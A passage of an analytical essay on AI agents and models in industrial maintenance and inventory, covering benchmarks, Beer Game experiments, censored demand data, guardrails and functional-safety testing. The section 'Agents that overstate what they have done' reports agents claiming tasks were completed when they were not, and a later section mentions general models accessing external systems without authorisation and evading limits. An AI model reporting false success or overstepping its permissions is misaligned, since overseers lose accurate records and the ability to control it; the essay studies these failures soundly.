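That is real transfer, and it is useful to a company with plenty of records for one machine and few for the rest. But the questions all have the same format, and their answer options come from a shared pool of 193 phrases. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the training would help a model diagnose a motor from raw vibration data, and even less about whether it would help the model order spare parts for the motor.

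Further training can also damage skills that nobody meant to change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an unpublished university project that trained two small models to memorise the AssetOpsBench tools. The Gemma model chose tools more accurately afterwards, but it kept only about 80% of its earlier accuracy on general multiple-choice questions. The Qwen3 model kept about 61%. These losses may not matter to a company that needs only the maintenance skill, but anyone hoping to build general competence by adding one domain after another would have to prevent them.

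### Pretrained time-series models on an unseen battery

Tests of time-series models compare broad training with data from a single machine more directly. Li and colleagues tested six methods of predicting when a lithium-ion battery's capacity would fall below 1.4 ampere-hours. They used three batteries from a NASA data set and made predictions after 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 charging cycles. When they trained a method on other batteries, they left the target battery out of the training data.

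| Method | Average error, in cycles | Battery 5 | Battery 6 | Battery 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, pretrained and fine-tuned on other batteries | 13.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 10.6 |
| Straight line through the battery's own history | 28.4 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Chronos, pretrained and fine-tuned | 31.8 | 69.2 | 19.4 | 6.9 |
| TTM, pretrained only | 33.5 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 26.2 |
| Formula for capacity loss | 37.4 | 101.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
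| Neural network trained only on other batteries | 45.4 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 82.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained TTM model was slightly worse on average than a straight line at predicting how this type of battery ages, so its broad pretraining on other signals was not enough. After fine-tuning on other batteries, its average error was about half that of the straight line. It also did far better than a network trained from scratch on other batteries, so the pretraining evidently helped it learn from few examples.

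However, the straight line and the capacity-loss formula, which follow each battery's own history, were the most accurate methods on Battery 6 and beat the fine-tuned TTM on Battery 18. They failed on Battery 5 because its capacity sometimes recovered for a while, which caused large errors in any method that assumed a steady decline. TTM had the best overall result because it avoided such errors on that one battery out of three. This is valuable when nobody can tell in advance which battery will behave oddly, but a fourth battery could easily change the ranking.

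Pretraining did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Fine-tuned Chronos made an average error of 69 cycles on Battery 5, where its forecast sometimes did not reach the failure threshold. For the waterworks, a sensible approach would be to try fine-tuning a pretrained model on whatever pump records exist and to check its forecasts against a simple trend line.

### A different kind of task

AssetOpsBench also shows that a model's skills can be uneven within a single line of work. Granite 3.3, a small model from 2025, solved 15 of 20 tasks that involved retrieving sensor data, 18 of 22 about failure types and 19 of 23 about time series, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3, a larger model from 2024, had similar results on the first three kinds and solved 7 of the work-order tasks. An evaluation limited to the sensor tasks would have greatly overestimated both models' competence.

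For most of the sensor tasks, the models could call ready-made tools, but the work-order assistant had to write short programs to search and count the records. These programs often failed to run. The failures may have come from weak programming skill rather than poor knowledge of maintenance, and stronger models have since become much better at programming.

Results with Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's database support this explanation. GPT-4o passed 32 of the 36 work-order tasks by writing queries to the database. On 139 tasks from an earlier release of AssetOpsBench, GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82%, and GPT-4.1 reached 83%.

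The real gain is probably smaller. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru scored GPT-4.1 at 0.708 on a scale closer to the original one, while Patel and colleagues had reported 0.65 using a different judging model. The first version of the new system passed only 55% of the tasks. Its makers then improved the instructions twice and retested it on the same tasks, so some of the final score may reflect tuning to the test. The corrections included giving the model the right database field names, which helped raise the pass rate on failure-type tasks from 30% to 93%.

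GPT-4o passed only 8 of 20 tasks that combined several kinds of work, most of which needed more than a query. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote fixed programs for each kind of question, with no language model, and these passed 99% of the tasks. They concede that someone would have to rewrite the programs for a new benchmark, so the programs are a clear example of high performance with almost no transfer.

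Tools matter just as much in PHMForge. Without the maintenance tools, Opus 4.6 completed 25% of the tasks instead of 80.8%. Across all the battery questions in everyday wording, replacing the tools with text lowered its success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. The wording was the same in both cases, although Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues attribute the drop to it. The comparison somewhat favours the tools, since some of the correct answers come from the same algorithms as the tools, according to Li and colleagues. Even so, much of an agent's apparent competence in a new domain comes from the people who supplied its tools.

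### What the results imply for the three views

The air-handler experiment is the most encouraging result for the view that competence adds up across domains, because training on one type of machine helped with others. The need for new tools is less encouraging, since PHMForge's first seven classes of equipment share 22 tools, while batteries alone have 17 more. Some of these are alternative ways of making the same prediction, so the number overstates the effort, but there's no sign that the earlier tools made the new ones unnecessary. Drexler could reply that AI services will eventually build the tools, which none of these benchmarks tests.

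Critics of narrow skill can point to the fall in performance when systems move from bearings to motors, and to the fixed programs that would have to be rewritten. InventoryBench also fits their view, since Gemini 3 Flash's ability to recognise a lost shipment came from outside inventory work. But the results with reversed maintenance rules weaken the case for treating a general model's good answers as proof of general intelligence. In Chollet's terms, a model that keeps recommending the same repair after the condition has reversed is showing skill from past experience.

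General progress in AI models has also carried over only partly to maintenance. From OpenAI's o1 to the leading models of early 2026, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 19.4 points, while the best score on DiagnosticIQ rose by 8.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8% on DiagnosticIQ, lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.6%. These results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on unfamiliar puzzles and might do better on DiagnosticIQ too.

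The case for specialised systems looks strongest where conditions are stable. The OR rule performed best when demand was steady, and it needs almost no computing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's fixed programs answered in 63 milliseconds on average, while a language model writing queries took about six seconds. When conditions changed, a general model combined with a specialised method usually gave the best results. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that specialised systems are valuable, but not their case for doing without general models. Specialised training can still improve results considerably, as it did for agents playing the Beer Game.

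### A test with unseen domains and a fixed budget

Most published scores say how well a system does after its developers have prepared it for a domain, and seldom how much preparation it needed. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose one improvement, which is to check whether a ranking of agents on some types of equipment predicts their ranking on another. With no ties, the usual measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation:

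ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

An AssetOpsBench competition with 149 teams gives some indication of how well competence carries over, although it compared public tasks with hidden ones rather than one machine with another. In the planning contest, the correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution contest, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a plausible range from −0.64 to 0.45. That range is too wide to show that the public ranking was worthless, but a buyer could not have relied on that ranking.

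A stable ranking would not settle the dispute over general intelligence, because the same agent could come first everywhere and still be bad at everything new. A better test would give each system a series of domains that its developers had never seen, and the same small budget for adapting to each, such as 40 hours of an engineer's time, ten weeks of records and $500 of computing. The domains could range from pumps, which PHMForge doesn't yet cover, to hospital linen and fresh fish. An outside body would have to choose them after the developers had finished training their systems, and replace them after each round.

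Four systems should take part:

- a general model that has had extra training on many industrial domains
- a copy of the same model that has had an equal amount of other training
- a specialised model that engineers build within the budget
- a simple rule, such as the base-stock formula or a trend line

The difference in performance between the two copies would measure how much competence carries over from earlier domains. If the industrially trained copy does better even in domains unlike those it trained on, and its lead grows with the number of earlier domains, competence is accumulating across domains. If its lead disappears as soon as the work is unfamiliar, the critics are right about the limits of narrow skill. If the specialised model usually performs best within the budget, companies have a strong practical reason to build specialised models, whatever the results imply about general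 intelligence.

The number of domains would matter much more than the number of questions, as the correlated questions in DiagnosticIQ show. If the difference between the two copies had a standard deviation of 10 points across domains, the average difference over 25 domains would have a standard error of 10/√25, or 2 points. A lead of more than about 4 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance. With four domains, the lead would have to be at least 10 points, and probably more.

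The organisers should also repeat the test with larger budgets, because a different model may win. A general model will probably do best after a day of preparation, while a specialised one may overtake it after a year of good data. The waterworks gets five complete failure histories a year, so it would care most about the results for small budgets.

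## Whether a limited domain makes a system reliable and safe

Even if the waterworks only ever uses its software to maintain pumps, it still needs to know how often the software will fail at that job (its reliability) and how much harm a failure could do (its safety). A reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are disastrous, and an unreliable one can be safe if staff easily catch its errors before they do harm.

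A limited domain should make a system both more reliable and safer. Software that only orders gaskets meets fewer kinds of situation than software that does any office work, so engineers can test a larger share of them, and its mistakes can only affect gasket orders. In TechTarget's *GenAI is ready for more autonomy, but supply chains are not*, the head of the medical shipping company Mercury says that its internal chatbot became reliable after the company narrowed what it could do. But Mercury also rebuilt the chatbot's data from verified documents, because the first version had used outdated files that contradicted newer ones. The cleaner data may explain the improvement as well as the narrower scope does.

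He also doesn't plan to let AI handle a delayed shipment by itself, since someone has to find another carrier, consult the customer and update the customs broker. Shipping is a narrow domain but not a simple one, so a fairer test of the argument would use a domain that is both, such as the Beer Game, in which each player chooses one number a week.

### Language models in the Beer Game

The game has four players in a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. A case in stock costs its owner $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders take a week to reach the supplier and shipments take two weeks to arrive. The players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. Their shared goal is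 to keep the whole chain's costs low.

In the standard version of the beer game, the public buys four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. The retailer runs short and might order 12 to catch up. The wholesaler, who doesn't know why orders have tripled, might order 20. This is called the bullwhip effect: swings in orders grow as they pass up the supply chain.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of a language model, ran each set-up 30 times and compared the results with those of teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. In a 20-week game, the best set-up cost an average of $652, about 80% less than the students' $3,207. Its agents had a spending cap, and a coordinating agent told them current customer demand. Without the cap or the demand information, the same model averaged $728, so most of the advantage came from the model.

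The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage because a few student teams did very badly and raised the average cost. Compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, the agents saved 62%. The best team spent $696. It is also unclear which model achieved the result. Long and colleagues credit Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, but they label it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in their detailed results. They did not compare the agents with a base-stock formula, which would have been the natural comparison for this task.

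Even in such a small domain, the choice of model made a large difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, while two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Small changes to the instructions also mattered. When Long and colleagues changed the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the two kinds of cost, the cost rose by 70% for the Qwen model and 22% for GPT-5 mini, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible.

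More information didn't always help either. A five-week history of demand, with an analysis of how much demand varied, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone.

### How small differences grow into large ones

Average costs hide how much the results varied. In a longer, 25-week game, Long and colleagues kept the demand, instructions and rules the same in all 30 runs:

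| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as share of average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |

The worst runs of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick cost more than twice their averages, although nothing about the game had changed.

Long and colleagues call this pattern "agent bullwhip", meaning that differences between identical runs grow up the chain and over time. To measure it, they pick a week and compare what the same player ordered in each run. If q(k, t) is the order that player k places in week t, counting up from the retailer, the growth from one player to the next is

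growth = Var q(k, t) / Var q(k − 1, t)

where Var is the variance across the repeated runs. If the wholesaler's orders have a standard deviation of 2 cases and the distributor's have one of 6, the growth is 36/4, or 9. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. Each player's orders also became less consistent as the game went on, so repeated decisions with feedback on costs did not make the agents steadier.

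The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one game. A chain of formulas can produce severe swings of this kind but not agent bullwhip, because a formula always returns the same order for the same inputs. A company that replaces its ordering formula with a language model therefore adds a new source of variation.

To separate this source from changes in demand, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order in two:

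Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

D is the public's demand over the whole game, and E is an average. The first part comes from differences in demand and the second from the agents' own decisions. The researchers then fixed demand at four cases a week in every run, which removed the first part. The orders still varied, and the variation was again larger further up the chain and later in the game.

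Their mathematical model explains why. Each player follows a sensible base-stock rule but makes a random error in its target. A retailer that orders ten cases too many this week will order ten too few next week, because the extra cases are already on their way. The wholesaler treats part of this swing as a real change in demand and revises its forecast, which makes its own orders swing further. If every player's errors have variance σ², the variance of player k's orders is at least

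2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here λ is the weight that a player's forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6, and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's, so the standard deviation is more than five times as large. The model allows negative orders, which the game doesn't, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they show that small errors can become large even when the agents aren't foolish.

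A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a language model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the runs still varied widely. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, because it overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects beer in transit.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a bad policy applied consistently would produce 30 identical runs. The votes must sometimes have chosen different orders. Suppose the model orders 8 cases in 52% of its answers and 16 in the other 48%. A vote of 100 answers will still choose 16 about a third of the time, and the delays in the chain then magnify the difference.

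*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports more favourable results for language models in the Beer Game. Its teams of identical agents also produced the ordinary bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those of human players. The two studies are compatible, since agents can be steadier than people and still too erratic to run unsupervised. The relevant comparison depends on whether a company is replacing a person or a formula.

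### Training and spending caps

Long and colleagues next trained Qwen-3 4B on the game with reinforcement learning. The model played groups of games, and a program compared the costs after each decision with the costs after the same player's decisions in the same week of the other games. Training then made the decisions followed by lower costs more likely. One model learned from all four roles, although each player saw only its own situation during a game. Demand in training was random, averaging between 5 and 20 cases a week, and the final test used the standard jump from 4 to 8.

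Training cut the average cost from $1,585 to $952 and the worst of 30 runs from $2,847 to $1,353, so even the worst trained run was cheaper than the average untrained one. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%. The untrained model played the same game under the same rules, so a limited domain alone did not make it reliable. Training made it much more reliable, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialised training. But the evidence comes from one small model and one pattern of demand, and the trained agents might cope less well with a seasonal product or a closed factory.

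When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, as four independent companies might, the chain did worse than with no training at all. Long and colleagues put this down to the lack of information about the whole chain's costs. But their best shared model had also learned from each player's own costs, so pooling the players' experience in one model may matter more than sharing the total cost. Either explanation is a problem for real supply chains, because companies would have to share their cost data or a model trained on everyone's experience.

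A spending cap is much easier to set up. Long and colleagues limited the agents' total spending to twice the total customer demand, which stopped them from placing huge orders when stock ran out. For the untrained Qwen-3 4B, the cap lowered the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average. In the 20-week game, caps cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for the Qwen model. Llama's standard deviation was still 37% of its average, down from 46%. Adding a cap to the trained model helped little.

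The researchers could set a good cap because they knew the total demand in advance, but a company would have to forecast it. If a company expected to sell four cases a week and capped orders at eight, and customers then wanted ten, the cap would guarantee a shortage.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be steadier. But the Beer Game leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real company, since its rules stay fixed, its stock counts are always right and every order reaches the supplier.

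### When conditions change

The gasket formula gives the same answer every time, yet it can fail almost completely after an ordinary change in the market. With demand of 100 a day, the target of 538 covers five days' demand 80% of the time. Suppose a competitor closes and demand rises to 130 a day, with the same standard deviation of 20. Expected demand over five days is now 650, so the target is

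(538 − 650) / (20 × √5) ≈ −2.5

standard deviations from the mean. The stock then covers the period's demand about 0.6% of the time. The software is working exactly as its designers intended, and the wholesaler runs out almost constantly.

A system that recalculates its forecast will recover, but perhaps slowly. If it averages the last 100 days, its forecast 20 days after the change is only 106, and its target of about 574 covers demand about 4% of the time. A system using a shorter history would react faster but would also mistake more random variation for real change, as Gemini 3 Flash did when demand was steady.

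Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to a given input stays the same. The rise in gasket demand is an example, because the formula would still work with the new average. In a semantic shift, the meaning of the data changes. For example, the waterworks might fit a new type of bearing that vibrates when healthy the way the old type did when worn. The detector would then need new examples, or at least a new definition of normal.

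Flehmig and colleagues consider semantic shifts the more serious threat. They argue that both conventional models and agents could fail in use even after a perfect score in testing, because tests before deployment cover only a snapshot of the conditions a system will meet. They think agents may one day adapt to semantic shifts without retraining, but that current methods aren't good enough. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it. De Silva and colleagues provide some support, as leading language models often kept recommending the old repair when the maintenance rules were reversed.

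Limiting the conditions a system will meet, like those inside Yokogawa's distillation column, probably improves reliability more than limiting its tasks. A company that limits its software to gaskets, for example, still can't control how many gaskets customers want.

### Data that the system has altered

Some systems affect the records their forecasts depend on. Sales records leave out customers who found the shelf empty, and how often that happens depends on the system's orders.

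This can hide a rise in demand completely. When the profit on a gasket was $1, the system held no safety stock and its target was 500. Everything the wholesaler sells in the next five days has to come from the 500 gaskets on the shelf or already on order, because later orders arrive too late. Sales therefore can't average more than 100 a day. If demand rises to 130, the system still records about 100, forecasts 100 and keeps its target at 500. With the target of 538, sales can average at most about 108 a day, so the system would record a rise of at most 8% instead of 30%.

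The error can also grow with each new order. Suppose the waterworks canteen buys fresh rolls each morning and throws away any left at night. Its customers want 100 rolls a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its software orders the average of recent sales. If the canteen starts with 100 rolls a day, it sells only about 92 on average, because sales fall on quiet days but can't exceed 100 on busy ones. The software then orders 92, and the canteen sells about 87. When the software orders 87, the canteen sells about 84. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes a statistical model that corrects for demand that goes unrecorded when stock runs out. In a simulated ordering problem, the model reduced lost sales even though the seller held less stock.

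Another remedy is to order more than seems necessary for a while and see how much customers buy. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) explains that some such experimentation is unavoidable when the seller sees only sales. In *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm that favours higher stock levels to collect informative data, and showed that its costs come close to the best possible over time.

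Many retailers choose a policy from old sales records and then leave it unchanged, according to *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026). They never run the experiment, and how much demand is missing from their records depends on stock levels that someone chose years earlier. Measuring lost sales directly may be the better investment, since the 2017 paper estimates that missing demand data cost about ten times as much as failing to plan for learning. Madeka and colleagues used page views at Amazon for this, but a warehouse that takes orders by phone would need staff to write down the requests they turn away.

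Maintenance systems have the same problem in a more dangerous form. In a year, the waterworks' detector catches 45 failing pumps and technicians repair them, so the records show only five failures, none of which followed an alarm. A new model trained only on recorded failures would rate strong vibration as harmless. If the waterworks installed it, failures would climb back towards 50 a year, and the next model would again link strong vibration to failure.

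The waterworks can avoid this by counting a cracked bearing as a failure when a technician finds one, provided the technician records it and the record reaches the people who train the model. Experiments are much less attractive there than in a warehouse, because holding an extra gasket costs $1, while leaving a damaged pump to fail costs $16,000 more than repairing it.

### Wrong records and wrong goals

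Starbucks had trouble with a much simpler kind of record. In September 2025, the company announced an app from the supplier NomadGo that automatically counted items such as milk and syrup in its North American stores. It retired the app in May 2026, saying it was moving to a single way of counting. Cunningham of Reuters reported that the app often confused similar types of milk or missed items.

The miscounts seem to have affected deliveries. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, quotes a shift supervisor who says that when the app counted too much of a product, the store didn't receive enough of it, and that the app became less accurate over time. This is one employee's account, and Starbucks has published no error rates. The company gave Fortune staff comments that praised the tool's purpose, although one said that the execution was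 "proving difficult".

The same thing can happen with the gaskets. If the count is always 50 too high, the target in effect falls from 538 to 488, and the chance of covering five days' demand falls from 80% to 39%, even if the forecast and the formula are both excellent. The app's domain was very narrow, but that didn't make it reliable, because recognising bottles on a crowded shelf is hard.

Wrong goals are harder to document. Fortune (2026) reports that Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs more than 110 Pizza Hut restaurants, has sued the chain for $100 million over Dragontail, an AI system that manages deliveries. Chaac claims that the system showed outside drivers too much about the restaurants' operations, which let the drivers put some orders ahead of others. According to Rogelberg, Chaac alleges that drivers picked orders with larger tips and bunched deliveries together. Tom's Hardware's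 *Pizza Hut's AI delivery system cooks up $100 million franchisee lawsuit* reports that delivery times allegedly rose from under 30 minutes to over 45 as a result.

These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the software could have done its job well while the drivers used its information to earn more. People respond even to a system with a narrow task, and engineers can easily leave those responses out of a test. The Beer Game is clearer evidence that a wrong goal can cause harm, because the agents that trained separately on their own costs made the whole chain more expensive.

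### Agents that overstate what they have done

A language-model agent can also fail at a task and report success. Patel and colleagues analysed the records of 881 agent runs on their data-centre maintenance tasks. An automated review could record up to two kinds of failure per run beyond those in an existing list. It found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed, and another 160 in which it failed to recover properly from an error.

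Patel and colleagues report that the 122 overstatements made up 23.8% of newly identified failures, which implies about 513 such failures in total. The overstatements occurred in at most 14% of all runs. The 122 cases are too many to dismiss, but neither percentage is a good estimate for current products, because the agents used models from 2025 or earlier and an automated reviewer can mistake a clumsy answer for a false one.

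At the waterworks, an agent might report that it had booked a repair for pump 17 when the program that creates work orders had crashed. The manager would think the repair was booked, but the technicians would never receive a work order. This is worse than an agent that stops with an error message, because nobody knows to step in, and the pump fails at a cost of $20,000 instead of $4,000. False reports also corrupt the evidence the company would use to decide how far to trust the agent. The waterworks should count work orders in its database and never rely on the agent's total.

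Specialised models mostly avoid this problem because they don't describe their work. Alibaba's ordering network returns a stock level, which may be wrong but doesn't indicate whether an order has reached the supplier. The software around it can still display "order sent" after a transmission has failed, but programmers can find that kind of fault and need to fix it only once.

### What keeps a general model inside its domain

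In all of these failures, the system stays within its line of work. A general model confined to a limited task can also go outside it, as happened in 2026 when general models accessed external systems without authorisation. Confinement therefore depends on how a model is deployed rather than on the model itself.

Testing a model alone can't show that the system built on it is safe, because one company may only let the model propose order quantities while another gives it a web browser and a payment card. A test of one setup also loses much of its value when someone adds a tool, widens a permission or installs a more capable model that can find a way around the old limits.

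Rare lapses matter because these systems act so often. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the restrictions, a system that makes 2,000 decisions a week, or about 104,000 a year, has about a 10% chance of at least one lapse in a year. Most companies couldn't detect a one-in-a-million lapse rate in a trial.

A specialised ordering model can output only a number, so its limited domain restricts the kinds of harm it can cause. Harm within that domain can still be frequent or large. For example, the model might mistakenly order 100,000 gaskets. A general model confined to ordering is less safe in one respect, because the kinds of harm it can cause depend on how well its restrictions hold.

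### Incidents and the data that are missing

Detailed public accounts of AI failures in industry and logistics in 2025 and 2026 appear to be scarce. The Starbucks app, the clearest case, counted stock but didn't decide what to order. The Pizza Hut case still rests on allegations, and Mercury's first chatbot only answered questions. None of the three is a well-documented example of an autonomous agent placing a ruinous order or cancelling a vital repair.

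Lawyers expect such cases. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* sets out four hypothetical ones:

- An agent reads duplicated demand data and orders far too much.
- An agent cuts the safety stock because its supplier data are out of date, and a production line stops.
- An agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in a shipment and pays for air freight.
- An agent reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment through extreme heat or cold.

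The first three begin with bad records, as at Starbucks. The article also says that AI agents manage about 40% of operations at Flexport, a freight forwarder, without human direction, and that Walmart uses agents to restock its network. If that is right, there should already be many small failures to study.

The scarcity of reports is poor evidence that the systems are safe. A company that orders too much stock can write off the loss without telling anyone the cause. According to Mondaq, standard contracts limit an AI vendor's liability to roughly the fees paid, so the customer usually bears the loss and may see little point in a public dispute. Newspapers are also more likely to hear about a tool that thousands of baristas use than about one that runs in the background at a warehouse.

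A useful collection of incident data would have to include systems that didn't fail, because a list of accidents can't give a failure rate. For every system, an industry body or insurer would need to know:

- whether it uses a formula, a specialised model or a confined general model, and what it has permission to do
- how long it has run and how many decisions it has made
- what each failure cost, what caused it and how long it took to discover
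- whether the harm stayed within the system's domain

Evidence of reliability would depend more on the number of separate systems and years observed than on the number of decisions. Alibaba's policy covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, but one faulty update could cause errors in all of them at once. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen less than once in 100 years of operation, researchers would need about 300 system-years without such a failure, such as 100 warehouses for three years.

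The most informative study would compare specialised models with confined general models that do the same job with the same permissions. If they failed equally often within the domain and neither caused harm outside it, the type of model would matter little, and companies could choose on cost. If only the general models caused harm outside it, Aguirre would have good evidence for treating generality as a danger in itself. Comparing narrow and broad uses of the same general model would show whether limiting the domain reduces failures. Researchers would have to match task difficulty, because companies tend to give their narrowest systems the easiest work.

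## Whether limits, human review and regulation can contain the errors

A company can try to keep the consequences of its software's mistakes small by setting fixed limits on the software, having people check its decisions, and following safety standards and laws. These measures can stop large, obvious errors fairly easily, but errors that look like normal decisions are much harder to stop.

### Caps on what the system may do

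A guardrail is a fixed limit on what a system may do, enforced from outside the model. The cap of 133 gaskets per order is a simple example. If a model misreads a file and outputs an order for 100,000 gaskets, the program that sends the orders cuts the number to 133. That program is short enough for an engineer to test thoroughly, which nobody can do with a neural network.

But a cap on single orders doesn't limit their total. Suppose the model overestimates demand and orders 133 gaskets a day while customers buy 100. Every order is within the cap, but after 30 days the wholesaler has nearly 1,000 gaskets too many. A limit on stock on hand plus stock on order would stop this sooner. If the normal level is 538 and the limit is 700, the total reaches the limit in five days.

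Neither limit would stop the model from ordering nothing for a week, which would empty the shelf, or from ordering the wrong part. The limit on total stock relies on the same count as the model, so a box of mislabelled seals would cause errors in both. A better check would use data that the model doesn't, such as a weekly count by hand.

A cap also can't prevent orders that are too small. The ordering rule that Baek and colleagues tested capped every order, but its orders were still too small when shipments went missing.

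Tight caps also block good orders. The spending caps in the Beer Game would do this if demand rose more than expected. The wholesaler could avoid the problem by holding any order above the cap until a planner has reviewed it, which would take little of the planner's time if such orders are rare.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also install a second, simpler controller that takes over when the learned one leaves a safe range. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by two international standards bodies, gives the most detailed guidance on such arrangements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

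The takeover has to happen early enough. Suppose a learned controller runs the pumps at the waterworks, and the pressure in a pipe must stay below 10 bar. The pressure can rise by up to 0.2 bar a second, and the simple controller needs 5 seconds to stop the rise. It must therefore take over at

limit − fastest rise × response time = 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 bar.

If the engineers set the takeover at 9.5 bar, the pressure could reach 10.5 bar. If they set it at 9 bar, the learned controller can never use the range from 9 to 10 bar, even when it could do so safely. Engineers can extend this calculation to equipment with many variables, but according to TR 5469 the resulting safe regions are typically conservative. If the limits are very tight, the learned controller behaves like the limiter, and the company gains nothing by installing it.

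Ordering software could fall back on the base-stock formula, but the formula often uses less information than the language model. When the gaskets in transit are lost at sea, for example, a supervisor program that rejects any order far from the formula's would block the language model's correction just when the wholesaler needs it. Here too, it would be better for the program to refer the order to a person.

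A reserve controller can also take over when the input data look unfamiliar, before the learned controller makes a mistake. Checking each reading against its usual range isn't enough, because normal readings can occur in an unfamiliar combination. For example, a pump may have run at high speed and in freezing weather during training, but never both at once. Measures of the model's confidence can help, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

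Flehmig and colleagues propose two monitors for AI agents. One flags unfamiliar inputs, and the other partly shows how the agent reached its output, so that an operator can judge whether to trigger the fallback. They add the second because an unfamiliar input may be harmless, so a detector that flags every change in conditions raises many false alarms. The proposal is sensible but untested, and works only if the operator has time to decide.

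Another option is to run two models and proceed only when both judge the situation safe. If each misses 1% of dangerous situations and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 0.01%. But if a tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in training data used for both, the pair misses about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as many. TR 5469 therefore recommends building the models with different teams, training data, sensors and hardware.

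### Protective equipment that the AI can't affect

A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the pump controller is doing. If the valve, its sensors and its power supply are separate from the AI, a fault in the AI can't disable them. Yokogawa's distillation column kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown for this reason, and Google's cooling system had separate limits in the local controls.

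The protection can still fail, so it matters how often the plant depends on it. Suppose an emergency shutdown fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once in ten years, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If an AI saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, the shutdown might be needed five times a year and would then fail about once in 20 years. The company should count activations before and after it installs the AI, because an increase may be the only visible sign of the added risk.

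Protective equipment also needs a safe state to return to. A chemical plant can shut down, but a wholesaler that stops ordering runs out of stock, and a waterworks that stops its pumps cuts off the water. The equipment protects only against hazards that its designers thought of, and a relief valve cannot stop a maintenance agent from cancelling the wrong repair.

### Why testing can't certify a learned controller

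Some companies may want the AI itself to perform the safety function, for example by deciding when to shut down a pump. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping dangerous failures of control equipment below a stated rate. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, each allowing a tenth of the failure rate of the one below. For equipment in continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

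To prove this by testing, a company would have to run the controller for a very long time. The probability of seeing no dangerous failure in t hours is e^(−rt), where r is the hourly rate of such failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the company needs this probability to be at most 0.05, so t must be at least 3.0/r. If r is one per million hours, that is 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one unit. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 541 years. Level 3 would take ten times as long.

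Yokogawa's 35-day run, even with no dangerous failure, was about 3,600 times too short to show level 2. (The controller didn't need to meet level 2, because separate equipment protected the plant.)

A company could test 342 units for a year instead, but the result would apply only to the conditions in which those units operated. If none of the sites had a severe frost, the test would provide little evidence of how the controller handles one. Retraining also produces a different controller, so the count should start again.

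Simulators can cover many hours of operation quickly, and TR 5469 recommends them for situations that are dangerous or expensive to create. It also recommends including rare but serious events more often than they happen in reality. But the results depend on how well the simulator matches the plant, which engineers have to check against physical tests. If the simulator leaves out a fault such as a sticking valve, running it for 3 million hours will not correct the result.

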